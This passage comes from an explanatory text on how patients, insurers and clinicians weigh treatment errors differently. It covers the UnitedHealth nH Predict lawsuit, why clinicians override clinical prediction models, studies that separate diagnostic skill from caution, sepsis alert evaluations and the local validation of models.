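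Such an estimate also raises a question about the label, because a model trained on the length of past stays learns only when care ended. Some patients go home because they can manage alone, and others because their coverage ran out. If the training data include both, the model's predictions reflect earlier coverage decisions, just as the stroke labels reflected earlier decisions about whom to scan.

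A hypothetical case shows how costs to the patient and the insurer can differ. A patient has a 10% risk of a serious fall if rehabilitation stops now, and one more week would prevent it. The extra week would cost the insurer $3,500, and a hospital stay after a fall would cost it $14,000. The patient would value avoiding the fall, including the pain and loss of independence, at $70,000, and would count an unnecessary week away from home as a $1,400 loss.

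| | Insurer | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one more week | $3,500 | $1,400 |
| Loss from a fall | $14,000 | $70,000 |
| Threshold for continuing | 25% | 2% |
| Expected gain from continuing at 10% risk | −$2,100 | +$5,600 |

Each threshold is the loss from another week divided by the loss from a fall. The insurer still has some reason to prevent a fall because it pays for the resulting hospital stay, but it would lose that reason if the patient changed insurer before falling. The patient's estate or family might have to choose between paying for the week and risking a fall.

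### What the court has and has not decided

A lawsuit over nH Predict began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

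In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that one of its affiliates insured Lokken, that his medical records show the fractures, and that the services he received after the denial were not covered. It says appeals were submitted on his behalf. It denies any liability and the allegations about its conduct, and says it acted reasonably and in good faith.

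Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law barred several of the plaintiffs' claims but let them sue for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the surviving question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The answer depends on who made the decisions, not on how well nH Predict works, so the case may end without a ruling on whether the tool's estimates are accurate or its threshold is fair to patients.

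| Disputed point | UnitedHealth's position | Position in court by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict made coverage decisions in place of doctors | Denies it | Undecided |
| UnitedHealth broke its contract with members | Denies it | Claim may proceed |
| Members overpaid for their insurance | Denies it and argues that the law bars such damages | Undecided |
| Members may sue together as a class | Opposes it | No class certified |

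The discovery order of 9 March 2026 requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce any projected savings on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) and records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. The order exempts the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. Without those, outside experts would find it hard to test the model as Obermeyer and colleagues tested the spending score.

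HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees who used the tool risked discipline if they missed the target. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. The target would leave almost no room for clinical judgement if it applied to each patient, but long stays could offset short ones if it applied to an average over many patients. The company must produce records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who recommended care, so evidence on this point may emerge.

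The discovery order cites a widely quoted figure from an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, used the figure to explain why older documents were relevant, and she made no finding that the denials were wrong. The company introduced the subsidiary and the tool together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the increase the tool caused.

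The other figure is a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered traces it to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every reversal corrected an error, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody reviewed the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% an overestimate for all denials, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would have the opposite effect.

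Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are similarly incomplete. According to the same article, these insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Roughly 10% of all denials were therefore reversed, and about 88% were never appealed. The high success rate is a good reason to audit a random sample of the unappealed denials.

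The plaintiffs also claim a loss for members who never needed rehabilitation. They argue that the policies were worth less than members paid for them, because the promised reviews did not take place (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth answers with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to reopen prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the court allowed the company to add that defence, without deciding whether it is correct (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

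The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting class certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since in the September entry the court postponed the plaintiffs' expert disclosures to 14 October and asked both sides to propose further changes. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September.

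Other insurers face related suits. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes one against Humana on nearly identical facts and one against Cigna over a system called PxDx. The Cigna complaint alleges that PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. The plaintiffs asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

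### What a clinician stands to lose

A doctor who misses a heart attack may face a lawsuit, an inquiry and years of self-reproach, none of which usually follows an unnecessary scan. To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused an injury. Most false alarms cause too little injury to be worth a lawsuit, so fear of liability mainly pushes doctors to avoid missing cases.

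Defensive medicine is care that a clinician gives mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit or complaint. In the opening example, the clinician's threshold is 2% and the patient's is 5%, so the clinician would give defensive treatment to patients with risks between those figures, although they would be better off without it. At a risk of 3%, the patient's expected gain from treatment is 0.03 × 19 − 0.97 × 1 = −0.4, while the clinician's is 0.03 × 49 − 0.97 × 1 = +0.5.

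Liability can work in the patient's favor. At a risk of 10%, the patient gains from treatment and the hospital loses. A clinician who fears missing a case will argue for treatment, which is what the patient would want.

An alert can change a clinician's personal risk because it leaves a record. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient later dies, a lawyer can show when the alert fired and who dismissed it. If this doubles the clinician's personal loss from a missed case, from 30 to 60 units, the treatment threshold falls from 2% to 1 / (1 + 19 + 60), or 1.25%. If no alert fired, the doctor could cite that in self-defence. If this reduced the personal loss to 10 units, the threshold would rise to 3.3%. The same alert system could therefore lead a doctor to treat too many flagged patients and to look less carefully at the rest.

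Researchers can estimate how strongly a dismissed alert affects a verdict by describing the same injury to mock jurors and varying only whether the doctor followed the computer's advice. But mock verdicts have no real consequences, and most real claims never reach a jury. Defensive medicine is also hard to measure by asking doctors about it. A doctor may order a scan out of habit, to reassure a patient or because the hospital earns money from it, and still name the fear of lawsuits as the reason. Comparing the care of similar patients whose doctors do and do not face lawsuits is a stronger test.

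Blame can also make a clinician less willing to act. If a patient taking an anticoagulant bleeds, the bleed follows from the physician's prescription, while a stroke in an untreated patient looks like the result of the disease. A physician who feels more responsible for the bleed will require a higher risk of stroke before prescribing. This may partly explain the reluctance that Dantas and colleagues describe, though physicians who judged bleeding to be more dangerous would behave the same way.

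More routinely, alerts take up clinicians' time. If checking an alert takes three minutes, staff spend three minutes divided by the PPV for each correct alert. With version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, that is about 12 minutes at Oregon and 23 minutes at Michigan if staff check each flagged patient once. If they had to check every high score, it would be two and a half hours at the four-hour PPV of 2%.

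Alerts burden clinicians beyond the minutes spent answering them. An alert may interrupt a nurse preparing drugs or a doctor talking to a family, and each then has to resume the task. Clinicians who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss alerts without reading them, which puts the next patient with a correct alert at risk. The hospital pays the same salaries whether a shift has five alerts or fifty, so its accounts may not show the difference.

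The burden of answering alerts raises a clinician's threshold for acting, while the fear of liability lowers it. If the time and disruption of acting on an alert count as 2 units of harm to the clinician, the total harm rises from 1 to 3, the benefit falls from 49 to 47, and the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. That is close to the patient's 5%, although neither adjustment reflects the patient's wishes. A clinician's decisions are therefore uncertain evidence of the costs behind them.

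### Where the three perspectives agree

With the values in the opening table, the risk of the condition determines who would choose treatment.

| Risk | Patient | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | No | No | No |
| 2% to 5% | No | No | Yes |
| 5% to 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The patient, the institution and the clinician agree on whether to treat patients at high or very low risk, and a good test can move people into those ranges. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk, and a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Of the 180 patients who test positive, 90 have the condition, so their risk is 50%. Of the 820 who test negative, 10 have it, a risk of 1.2%. All three would now treat the first group and not the second, without changing their view of how bad it is to treat someone unnecessarily or to miss someone who has the condition.

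A slightly worse test, with a sensitivity of 80%, would leave part of the dispute unresolved, because the risk after a negative result would be 2.4% and the clinician would still want to treat. Testing also has harms and takes staff time, so the patient, the institution and the clinician may disagree about whether to test.

Changing who bears a loss can also bring the parties' thresholds closer together. In the rehabilitation example, the insurer's threshold is 25% because it bears $14,000 of the loss from a fall. If it also had to bear $21,000 of the patient's loss, its threshold would fall to 10%. A rule that protected clinicians from blame when they followed a reasonable policy would reduce the 30 units that separate their threshold from the patient's. Such a rule would help patients at 3% risk but could hurt patients at 10% risk if the hospital's policy was to withhold treatment from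 them.

### Whether a doctor may count other patients' needs

The 3 units behind the hospital's higher threshold could be a loss of health to another patient rather than a financial cost. Suppose the ward has one free bed, and the next person who needs it would gain 3 units. A patient at the hospital's threshold of 20% risk would also gain 0.2 × 19 − 0.8 × 1 = 3 units from treatment. Below that threshold, the next person would gain more from the bed.

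On this argument, a physician may properly refuse a bed to a patient who would benefit from it. If two patients have the same possible harm and benefit but risks of 10% and 30%, their expected gains from the bed are 1 and 5. A physician who considers only the patient in the room gives the bed to whoever arrives first, and 4 units of expected gain are lost if that is the lower-risk patient. Emergency departments already see the sickest patients before those who have waited longest. Liu and colleagues likewise include ethical, economic and social constraints among the values that belong in a medical decision.

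The main objection concerns the physician's role. Patients tell doctors private facts and accept risky treatment partly because they expect the doctor to be on their side. They may become less open if they suspect the doctor is saving the bed for someone else. Bedside decisions are also hard to check. One doctor may withhold a bed that another would give, and patients who know how to complain may get more than those who do not.

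A published rule answers much of this objection. Managers, clinicians and patients' representatives can agree on a threshold for times when beds are short. The doctor then applies it openly and can still argue for an exception. The rule has to change with the shortage, because a threshold of 20% is not justified on a night when half the beds are empty.

The argument also applies only to losses that fall on other patients. This includes time spent on a false alarm if another patient is waiting, but not a doctor's fear of a lawsuit. An insurer that ends a rehabilitation stay to save $3,500 would have to show that the money pays for other members' care or lowers their premiums, since no other patient has a claim on money that becomes profit. It would then have to compare the other members' gain with the patient's loss.

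## Why clinicians depart from a model's recommendation

A doctor may leave a flagged patient untreated for several reasons, such as keeping the bed for someone else. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of sepsis and the hospital's threshold is 20%, so the system recommends treatment. The doctor will treat only if their own estimate of the risk is above their own threshold and they have the means to act. The table lists five reasons why this patient might go untreated.

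| Reason | Doctor's estimate | Doctor's threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra knowledge | 8%, correctly | 20% | An inhaler caused the fast pulse |
| Misjudged risk | 8%, wrongly | 20% | The doctor is too reassured by the lack of fever |
| Different error costs | 30% | 40% | The doctor worries more about needless antibiotics |
| Distrust | 10%, ignoring the model | 20% | The model was built at another hospital |
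| No time or means | 30% | 20% | No nurse is free to start treatment |

Each reason for departing from a recommendation needs a different response. Training could help the doctor who misjudges the risk, but not the one who has no nurse. Pressing doctors to follow the model more often would harm the patient with the inhaler.

### Two hospitals with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians reject. Suppose hospitals F and G each get 100 alerts, and 30 of the alerts at each hospital are for patients who have the condition. Doctors at each hospital reject 60 of their 100 alerts.

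| | Hospital F | Hospital G |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts rejected | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected patients with the condition | 3 (5%) | 18 (30%) |
| Alerts accepted | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted patients with the condition | 27 (68%) | 12 (30%) |

Doctors at F and G both override 60% of the model's alerts. At F, patients whose alerts the doctors accept are far more likely to have the condition than patients whose alerts they reject, which shows that the doctors have information that the model lacks. At G, the condition is about equally common in both groups, so the doctors' choices are no better than random.

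The outcomes at G make it unlikely that doctors rejected alerts because they knew something the model didn't, but don't show which of the other explanations is right. The scores and times of the rejected alerts would help distinguish them. Doctors with a higher threshold than the hospital's should mostly reject alerts for patients whose scores are just above the hospital's threshold. A staff shortage should produce more rejections on busy shifts, while distrust should affect high and low scores alike. These patterns can overlap, since doctors on a busy shift may also misjudge more patients.

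A low override rate doesn't show that the model changed anything. A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics will agree with a sepsis alert, and most of the septic patients whom version 1 of the Epic model caught at Michigan already had antibiotics ordered. In one sepsis programme, nurses held back about 45% of alerts, but this figure doesn't show how often they were right. Treatment may also prevent the predicted outcome, so an alert that a doctor was right to accept looks like a false alarm in the records.

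### What heart-pump teams give as their reasons

Interviews can reveal reasons that don't appear in a log of accepted and rejected alerts. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) studied how hospital teams choose patients for a ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that does part of the heart's work. Many patients with end-stage heart failure cannot have a transplant, and the pump is their only chance of living longer, but many recipients die soon after the operation. The researchers designed a tool that put a small chart of predicted survival in the corner of the slides for the team's weekly meeting.

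Researchers interviewed nine senior cardiologists and surgeons and eight other staff, including nurse practitioners, at three US hospitals. None of the hospitals would let them show predictions for patients under consideration, so they used invented cases. The interviews therefore show what clinicians think of such predictions, but not how often they would override them.

Physicians often distrusted models. They wanted a model to have gone through clinical trials, appeared in a good journal, and been validated on their own hospital's data. "It's better to be homegrown," one said. Asking for local validation is reasonable, given how much the Epic model's results vary between hospitals.

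One of the three hospitals had used a nationally validated model in its meetings for a year, but stopped after two journal articles reported that such models were badly miscalibrated. Lack of time also contributed, because a nurse practitioner had to enter each patient's data by hand. The hospital's record system contained four other models for predicting outcomes after an implant, but the clinicians never used them because they also required manual entry. An override rate would miss this lack of use because it covers only predictions that clinicians requested.

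Physicians also believed they had knowledge that the model lacked. One surgeon said that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than a less sick, less motivated one, and that the data do not capture this. The surgeon might be right, but a doctor who overrates motivation would say the same. A hospital could test this by having surgeons rate each patient's motivation before the operation, then checking whether the ratings predict survival among patients with the same predicted risk. Another clinician admitted giving too much weight to the last three cases out of about 100, which is a likely source of misjudgement.

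Some reasons concerned the surgeons' own performance ratings, which compare the number of patients who died with the number expected to die. One surgeon explained that if a high-risk patient did poorly, the team might have to turn down the next ten similar patients and operate on lower-risk ones until its rating recovered. One patient could therefore receive an implant and another with the same predicted survival be refused, depending on the team's rating at the time. Nurse practitioners and other staff said that cardiologists had incentives to give implants to more patients, and sicker ones, whereas the staff thought more about quality of life afterwards. But they hesitated to contradict a physician, so the team's decision did not always reflect their view.

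The clinicians also disagreed about what the prediction meant for the decision. Shown the same survival estimate, some concluded that the pump would be futile and others that the patient needed it immediately. Both conclusions were possible because the chart showed survival with a pump but not how much longer the patient would live than without one. A clinician who departs from such a prediction may only be estimating that difference themselves.

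### Heart attack tests that no single threshold explains

To tell whether doctors' decisions reflect how they weigh different errors or a misjudgement of risk, researchers with large datasets compare the decisions with predicted risks and later outcomes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, for example, found that physicians both overtest and undertest for heart attacks. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with a 1% risk and 100 with a 20% risk, and tests half of each group. A doctor worried enough about missing heart attacks to test patients at 1% risk would also test everyone at 20%, while one who cared most about avoiding needless tests would test nobody at 1%. No single risk threshold would lead a doctor to test half of each group, so general caution cannot explain these decisions.

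The two remaining explanations are that the doctor misjudged the risk or knew something the model did not. They imply different outcomes for the 50 high-risk patients whom the doctor did not test. If the doctor had good reasons not to test them, few should have had a heart attack. If 10 of them did, the 20% that the model predicted, then the doctor's reasons did not help identify patients at lower risk.

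This argument assumes that later records reveal the heart attacks that doctors missed. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) notes that an earlier version of the heart attack study counted patients as recovered if they did not return to the hospital. Patients who went elsewhere would also count as recovered, which would make the decision not to test look better than it was, while patients who returned with a new heart attack would make it look worse.

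The argument also assumes that each kind of error does the same harm to all patients with the same risk. Some of the untested patients might have been too frail for the treatment that would follow a positive test. They would gain little from a test even at 20% risk, so a doctor who judged their risk correctly could still be right not to test them. A researcher without information on frailty would mistake this for undertesting.

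### Telling skill from caution among radiologists

Another way to separate the reasons is to compare doctors who see similar patients. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The method relies on quasi-random assignment, meaning that which radiologist reads an image is unrelated to how ill the patient is, so differences in diagnosis rates come from the radiologists rather than their patients.

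In an invented example, three radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 150 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| L | 230 | 90 | 10 | 140 |
| M | 230 | 70 | 30 | 160 |

K and L could be equally skilled. L finds 10 more cases than K and raises 70 more false alarms, so L may be willing to accept seven false alarms for each extra case, while K is not. But M diagnoses more patients than K and also misses more cases. A lower threshold can't explain this, because it would only add diagnoses, so M must be worse than K at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

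The comparison of K and L is less certain. The data show only one combination of missed cases and false alarms for each radiologist, so they don't show what K would have done with a lower threshold. L might be more skilled as well as more cautious. Chan and colleagues say that skill and preferences "may be partially identified", meaning that the data narrow the possible explanations but don't always leave only one. Getting a single figure for how heavily each radiologist weighs missed cases against false alarms requires a further assumption about how false alarms rise as the threshold falls.

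Skill also affects how many patients a doctor should diagnose. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and every radiologist diagnoses it when they think a patient's risk is above 5%. A radiologist who can't read X-rays at all should diagnose all 1,000, because each has a 10% risk as far as that radiologist can tell, while one who reads them perfectly should diagnose only the 100 who have it. Both weigh missed cases against false alarms in the same way, but a researcher who assumed they were equally skilled would conclude that the one who diagnosed everyone was far more afraid of missing a case.

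Earlier research often assumed that decision-makers differ only in skill or only in preferences. According to Ribers and Ullrich, a well-known study of bail decisions assumed that judges predicted risk equally well and differed only in leniency, while a study of caesarean sections let doctors' skill vary but gave them all the same preferences. Chan and colleagues allow both to vary and find that differences in skill account for much of the wide variation in radiologists' diagnosis rates.

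The method can give misleading results if patients are not randomly assigned to radiologists. Suppose a hospital sends its hardest images to its best radiologist. That radiologist will miss more cases than colleagues with easy images, so the method may underestimate the radiologist's skill. If the radiologist's patients are also more likely to have pneumonia, a high diagnosis rate could be mistaken for excessive caution.

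### Antibiotics before the test result arrives

Ribers and Ullrich avoided the problem of missing outcomes by studying decisions about antibiotics that Danish family doctors make before a reliable test result arrives. The doctors send urine samples to a hospital laboratory to check for a bacterial infection, but the result takes several days and the patient needs a decision at once. The laboratory result then shows whether each patient had an infection, whatever the doctor decided. These doctors do not earn money from the drugs they prescribe, which removes one possible motive for prescribing them.

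The researchers trained a model to predict the laboratory result from national records. Its predictors included age, income, employment, past prescriptions, earlier test results and hospital stays, along with the same information about other members of the household. They then estimated three quantities for each clinic:

- how well its doctors use the kind of information found in the records,
- how well they use what they learn in the clinic, from symptoms or a quick urine test,
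- how much weight they give to antibiotic resistance.

Every antibiotic prescription contributes a little to resistance, which harms other patients later. On average, the doctors gave the resistance caused by one prescription 0.56 times the weight of curing one patient, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between clinics. Prescribing to a patient without an infection therefore has a harm of 0.56, and prescribing to a patient with one has a net benefit of 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, because that prescription also contributes to resistance. This makes the threshold for prescribing a 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.44) = 56% risk of infection. The threshold would be 43% for a clinic one standard deviation below the average weight and 69% for a clinic one standard deviation above it.

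The clinics also differed in skill. More than a third did not use the information in the records, and clinics with more patients per doctor used it less. Their doctors may have lacked time, although busy clinics may also differ in other ways. The average clinic got more information from its own examination and tests than from the patient's history. In a revised version of the paper, *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, Ribers and Ullrich (2023) again report that doctors vary both in diagnostic skill and in how they make the trade-off.

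The researchers used these estimates to simulate two separate changes, one giving doctors the model's prediction for each patient and the other making them care more about resistance. They also simulated a third policy, which overrules doctors where the model is most accurate and moves prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients. This policy keeps the number of treated infections the same and does not depend on the estimates of how much each type of error matters.

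| Policy | All prescriptions | Prescriptions without an infection | Infections treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see the prediction | −4,146 (25.4%) | −2,831 (44.4%) | −1,315 (13.2%) |
| Doctors give resistance more weight | about −4,120 | −2,133 (33.4%) | −1,990 (20.0%) |
| The model moves prescriptions | −1,633 (10.0%) | −1,607 (25.2%) | No change |

Better information and greater concern about resistance reduce prescribing by the same amount, but better information leaves 675 fewer infections untreated. A health service that only urged its doctors to prescribe less would be trying to change how they weigh the harms of over- and undertreatment, when the problem is their skill in identifying infections.

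The value of showing doctors the prediction depends on *w*, the weight given to resistance. If each cured patient counts as 1, the gain is *w* times the number of prescriptions avoided, minus the number of infections left untreated. We calculate that with *w* at 0.56 for everyone, showing the prediction gains about 1,010 units and letting the model move prescriptions gains about 910. With *w* at 0.3, showing the prediction loses about 70 units, while moving prescriptions still gains about 490. Misjudging how much weight doctors give each kind of error could therefore lead a health service to choose the wrong policy.

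The estimate depends on the model's predictions being unbiased for each clinic's patients. Suppose the model predicts a 50% risk for a group of patients, but 60% of those at one clinic have an infection, because its doctors send samples only from patients with severe symptoms. A doctor with a threshold of 56% would rightly treat them all. A researcher who trusted the 50% would conclude that the doctor's threshold was below 50% and that the doctor cared less about resistance than most. Ribers and Ullrich tested for such bias and, for nearly all the doctors, could not reject the hypothesis that the predictions were unbiased. Their data cover only patients whose doctors sent a sample to a laboratory, so the results may not apply to patients treated without a laboratory test.

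The weight of 0.56 also reflects motives unrelated to resistance. A doctor who worries about side effects will prescribe less and so appear to care more about resistance, while fear of a complaint from an untreated patient has the opposite effect. The estimate describes how doctors behave, but it can't distinguish between these motives.

### Comparing a model with prescribers under a stated trade-off

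If a hospital states how bad it considers each kind of error, it doesn't have to infer this from its doctors' decisions. For many infections, doctors choose between a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which acts on fewer kinds of bacteria, and a broad-spectrum one, which is more likely to work but which hospitals try to save for resistant infections. Suppose a hospital would accept up to five extra broad-spectrum courses to prevent one treatment failure. If the broad-spectrum drug always works, doctors should choose it when the narrow one has more than a 1 in 5 chance of failing.

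The hospital could then compare its prescribers with two models on the same 100 past patients.

| | Broad-spectrum courses | Treatment failures | Total, with a failure counted as five courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Model 1 | 20 | 9 | 65 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 15 | 85 |

Model 1 is better than the prescribers however a hospital weighs failures against broad-spectrum courses, because it reduces both. Model 2 saves 20 broad-spectrum courses but causes five more failures, so it is better only if a hospital considers one failure less bad than four extra courses. This hospital set the ratio at five, so the prescribers do better than Model 2. Without a stated ratio, Model 2's two-thirds cut in broad-spectrum use could have sounded like a clear success.

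Researchers can also design a comparison that needs no ratio. Ribers and Ullrich describe a 2019 study in which Yelin and colleagues predicted which antibiotics each patient's bacteria would resist, then reassigned drugs among the patients while keeping the total use of each drug the same. Any reduction in mismatched treatment was an improvement under every ratio, since no drug was used more. But such a comparison can't show whether the hospital should use less of a drug overall.

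These comparisons depend on inferring from the records how well a drug the patient didn't receive would have worked. A laboratory test of the bacteria against several drugs provides most of this information, but it doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered anyway, or whether the prescriber prevented an allergic reaction by choosing a different drug.

### What happens when hospitals use the alerts

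Simulations like the Danish one assume that doctors will take a prediction into account as soon as they have it, but experience so far gives little reason to expect this. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* (Talianu, Fraser-Krauss et al., 2025) reviews 37 papers and concludes that AI systems for this purpose "have largely failed to integrate into clinical settings", although some match clinicians' accuracy. It attributes this to tools that cover only a narrow part of the treatment decision, neglect of how staff work, and a lack of proper evaluation. It also notes that doctors often depart from ordinary prescribing guidelines because of team hierarchy and too much reliance on intuition, so distrust of software is only part of the explanation.

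*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) measured what changed after two children's emergency departments adopted a sepsis alert. When a child's score passed the threshold, the alert interrupted the nurse, and staff were supposed to meet briefly about the child. The model was less accurate in use than the vendor had reported.

| Children with sepsis | Before the alert | After the alert |
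|---|---|---|
| Number, out of all visits | 741 of 268,102 (0.28%) | 1,114 of 331,061 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 87% | 84% |
| Days free of intensive care | 6 | 5 |

Children received their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner after the alert began (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). Antibiotics came 10 minutes sooner, but this result was borderline, with an interval from 19.1 minutes sooner to 0.1 minutes later. None of the changes in the last three rows was statistically significant, and days free of intensive care fell, which is a change for the worse.

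The death rate among children with recorded sepsis fell from 6.1% before the alert to 4.7% after it. This may partly reflect more recording of mild cases, since sepsis diagnoses became about a fifth more common. Deaths among these children per 100,000 visits fell much less in relative terms, from 16.8 to 15.7. However, the study is too small to rule out a real benefit. By our calculation, the change in the death rate could be anything from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.7.

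A shorter average time to treatment also doesn't show how many staff followed the alert. The average would fall by the same amount if treatment started 10 minutes sooner for every child or 50 minutes sooner for one in five. Other parts of emergency care may also have changed between 2021 and 2024, which could have made treatment faster.

A randomised trial can separate the effect of an alert from these other changes, but low adherence makes its results hard to interpret. Suppose software shows staff a random half of the alerts and hides the rest. Staff treat 50% of patients early when they see the alert and 40% when they do not. The death rate is 9.6% when staff see the alert and 10.0% when they do not.

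The alert reduced the death rate by 0.4 percentage points. It changed the treatment of only 10% of patients, so early treatment reduced the death rate among those patients by 0.4 / 0.10, or 4 points. This calculation assumes that the alert affects patients only through early treatment and does not lead staff to treat anyone later than they otherwise would. The first assumption would be false if the alert took a nurse away from another patient.

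The trial would need roughly 90,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the death rate, but fewer than 1,000 to detect a fall of 4 points. A smaller trial that finds no effect on deaths might therefore mean that the treatment does not help, or that the alert hardly changed who received it. A hospital needs to record when treatment started in both groups to tell which is more likely. If an alert speeds up treatment for most patients and the death rate still doesn't fall, the recommendation is in doubt.

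### Lost benefit or needed correction

Whether departures help or harm patients depends partly on the threshold. As with any set of alerts, acting on the rejected ones would have been worthwhile only if the share of those patients with the condition was above the threshold. At hospital F it was 5%, and at hospital G it was 30%. With a threshold of 20%, one correct alert is worth four false alarms, which gives these values per 100 alerts:

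- acting on all of them: 30 − 70/4 = 12.5
- acting on those that doctors at F accept: 27 − 13/4 = 23.75
- acting on those that doctors at G accept: 12 − 28/4 = 5

The doctors at F nearly double the value of the alerts, and those at G lose more than half of it. For someone with a threshold of 40%, however, the alerts do more harm than good, so rejecting 60 of them at G is an improvement even if the doctors choose which ones at random.

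The heart attack and antibiotic studies are the best evidence that patients lose a benefit when doctors depart from a model's recommendation. Different values can't fully explain why doctors test people at low risk while missing others at high risk, and many Danish clinics didn't use information already in the records. But both studies compare doctors with predictions that most of the doctors never saw. They show that a prediction could have improved decisions, but they don't show that doctors who reject one are usually wrong.

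Good evidence shows that clinicians need to correct models' recommendations. Most patients flagged by version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model did not develop sepsis, so a doctor who withholds antibiotics from most of them may be using the alert properly. A doctor is also right to admit a pneumonia patient with asthma despite a low predicted risk, and to reject more alerts at a hospital where the condition is rarer.

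Counting the departures that correct a model's errors requires measuring the intended outcome, because a poor label can make a good departure look like an error. For example, a doctor may enrol a very ill patient in a care programme despite low predicted spending. If the patient's bills stay low, an evaluation based on spending will treat the model's prediction as correct and the doctor's decision as a mistake.

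Doctors can't be relied on to correct a model's recommendations, even when a programme gives them the final say. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a score that predicted spending rather than medical need, and the doctors who used it did little to make up for the difference. A low override rate there would have been a sign that doctors were leaving the score's errors in place.

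## Checking and updating a model at a new hospital

Doctors correct only some of a model's errors, so a hospital should look for errors before anyone acts on the model's alerts. Local validation tests a model on patients at the hospital that will use it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that it should replace external validation, which tests a model on patients from somewhere else, as the standard a model has to meet. Researchers often choose outside data because they are easy to get, and a good result applies only to the hospital and period the data came from.

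Youssef and colleagues propose recurring local validation, in which a hospital tests a model before using it and repeats the test for as long as the model is in use. They base the proposal on other researchers' findings and do not test it themselves. External validation can still save work, since a hospital has little reason to spend months on a model that has failed everywhere else.

### Checking the label and the inputs

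The first check, which doesn't need any predictions, is to apply the developer's definition of the outcome to local records and have clinicians read a sample of the charts. If 15 of 50 patients who meet a sepsis definition had no infection, the label means something different locally. Missed cases are harder to find. If 2% of the patients who don't meet the definition have sepsis, a random sample of 50 of their charts will contain about one case. Clinicians will find more by reading the charts of patients who seemed ill but didn't meet the definition.

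The later steps can't fix a bad label, because they all measure the model against that label. The hospital has to change the label, as the maker of the spending score did, or reject the model.

The inputs also need checking. If a laboratory reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre and the model expects millimoles per litre, every lactate value will be nine times too high. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a thorough check of a Scottish model. The trained model might have leaked patient information, so the developers could not take it out of its secure data environment and had to rebuild it elsewhere. They reproduced the data processing until every input matched, then compared the new model's AUROC and calibration with the original results.

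### Running the model silently

In silent mode, the system records the model's predictions without showing them to staff, and the hospital later compares them with what happened to the patients. Old records can provide a first test, but a silent run also reveals problems with live data, such as laboratory results that arrive too late. The silent run is also the hospital's best chance to see what happens to high-risk patients when staff receive no alerts.

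The length of the run depends on how common the outcome is. At a hospital where 2% of patients have it, staff need about 5,000 patients to observe 100 outcomes. If the model flags 80 of those 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. If it flags 16 of 20, the interval is 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good alert from a mediocre one.

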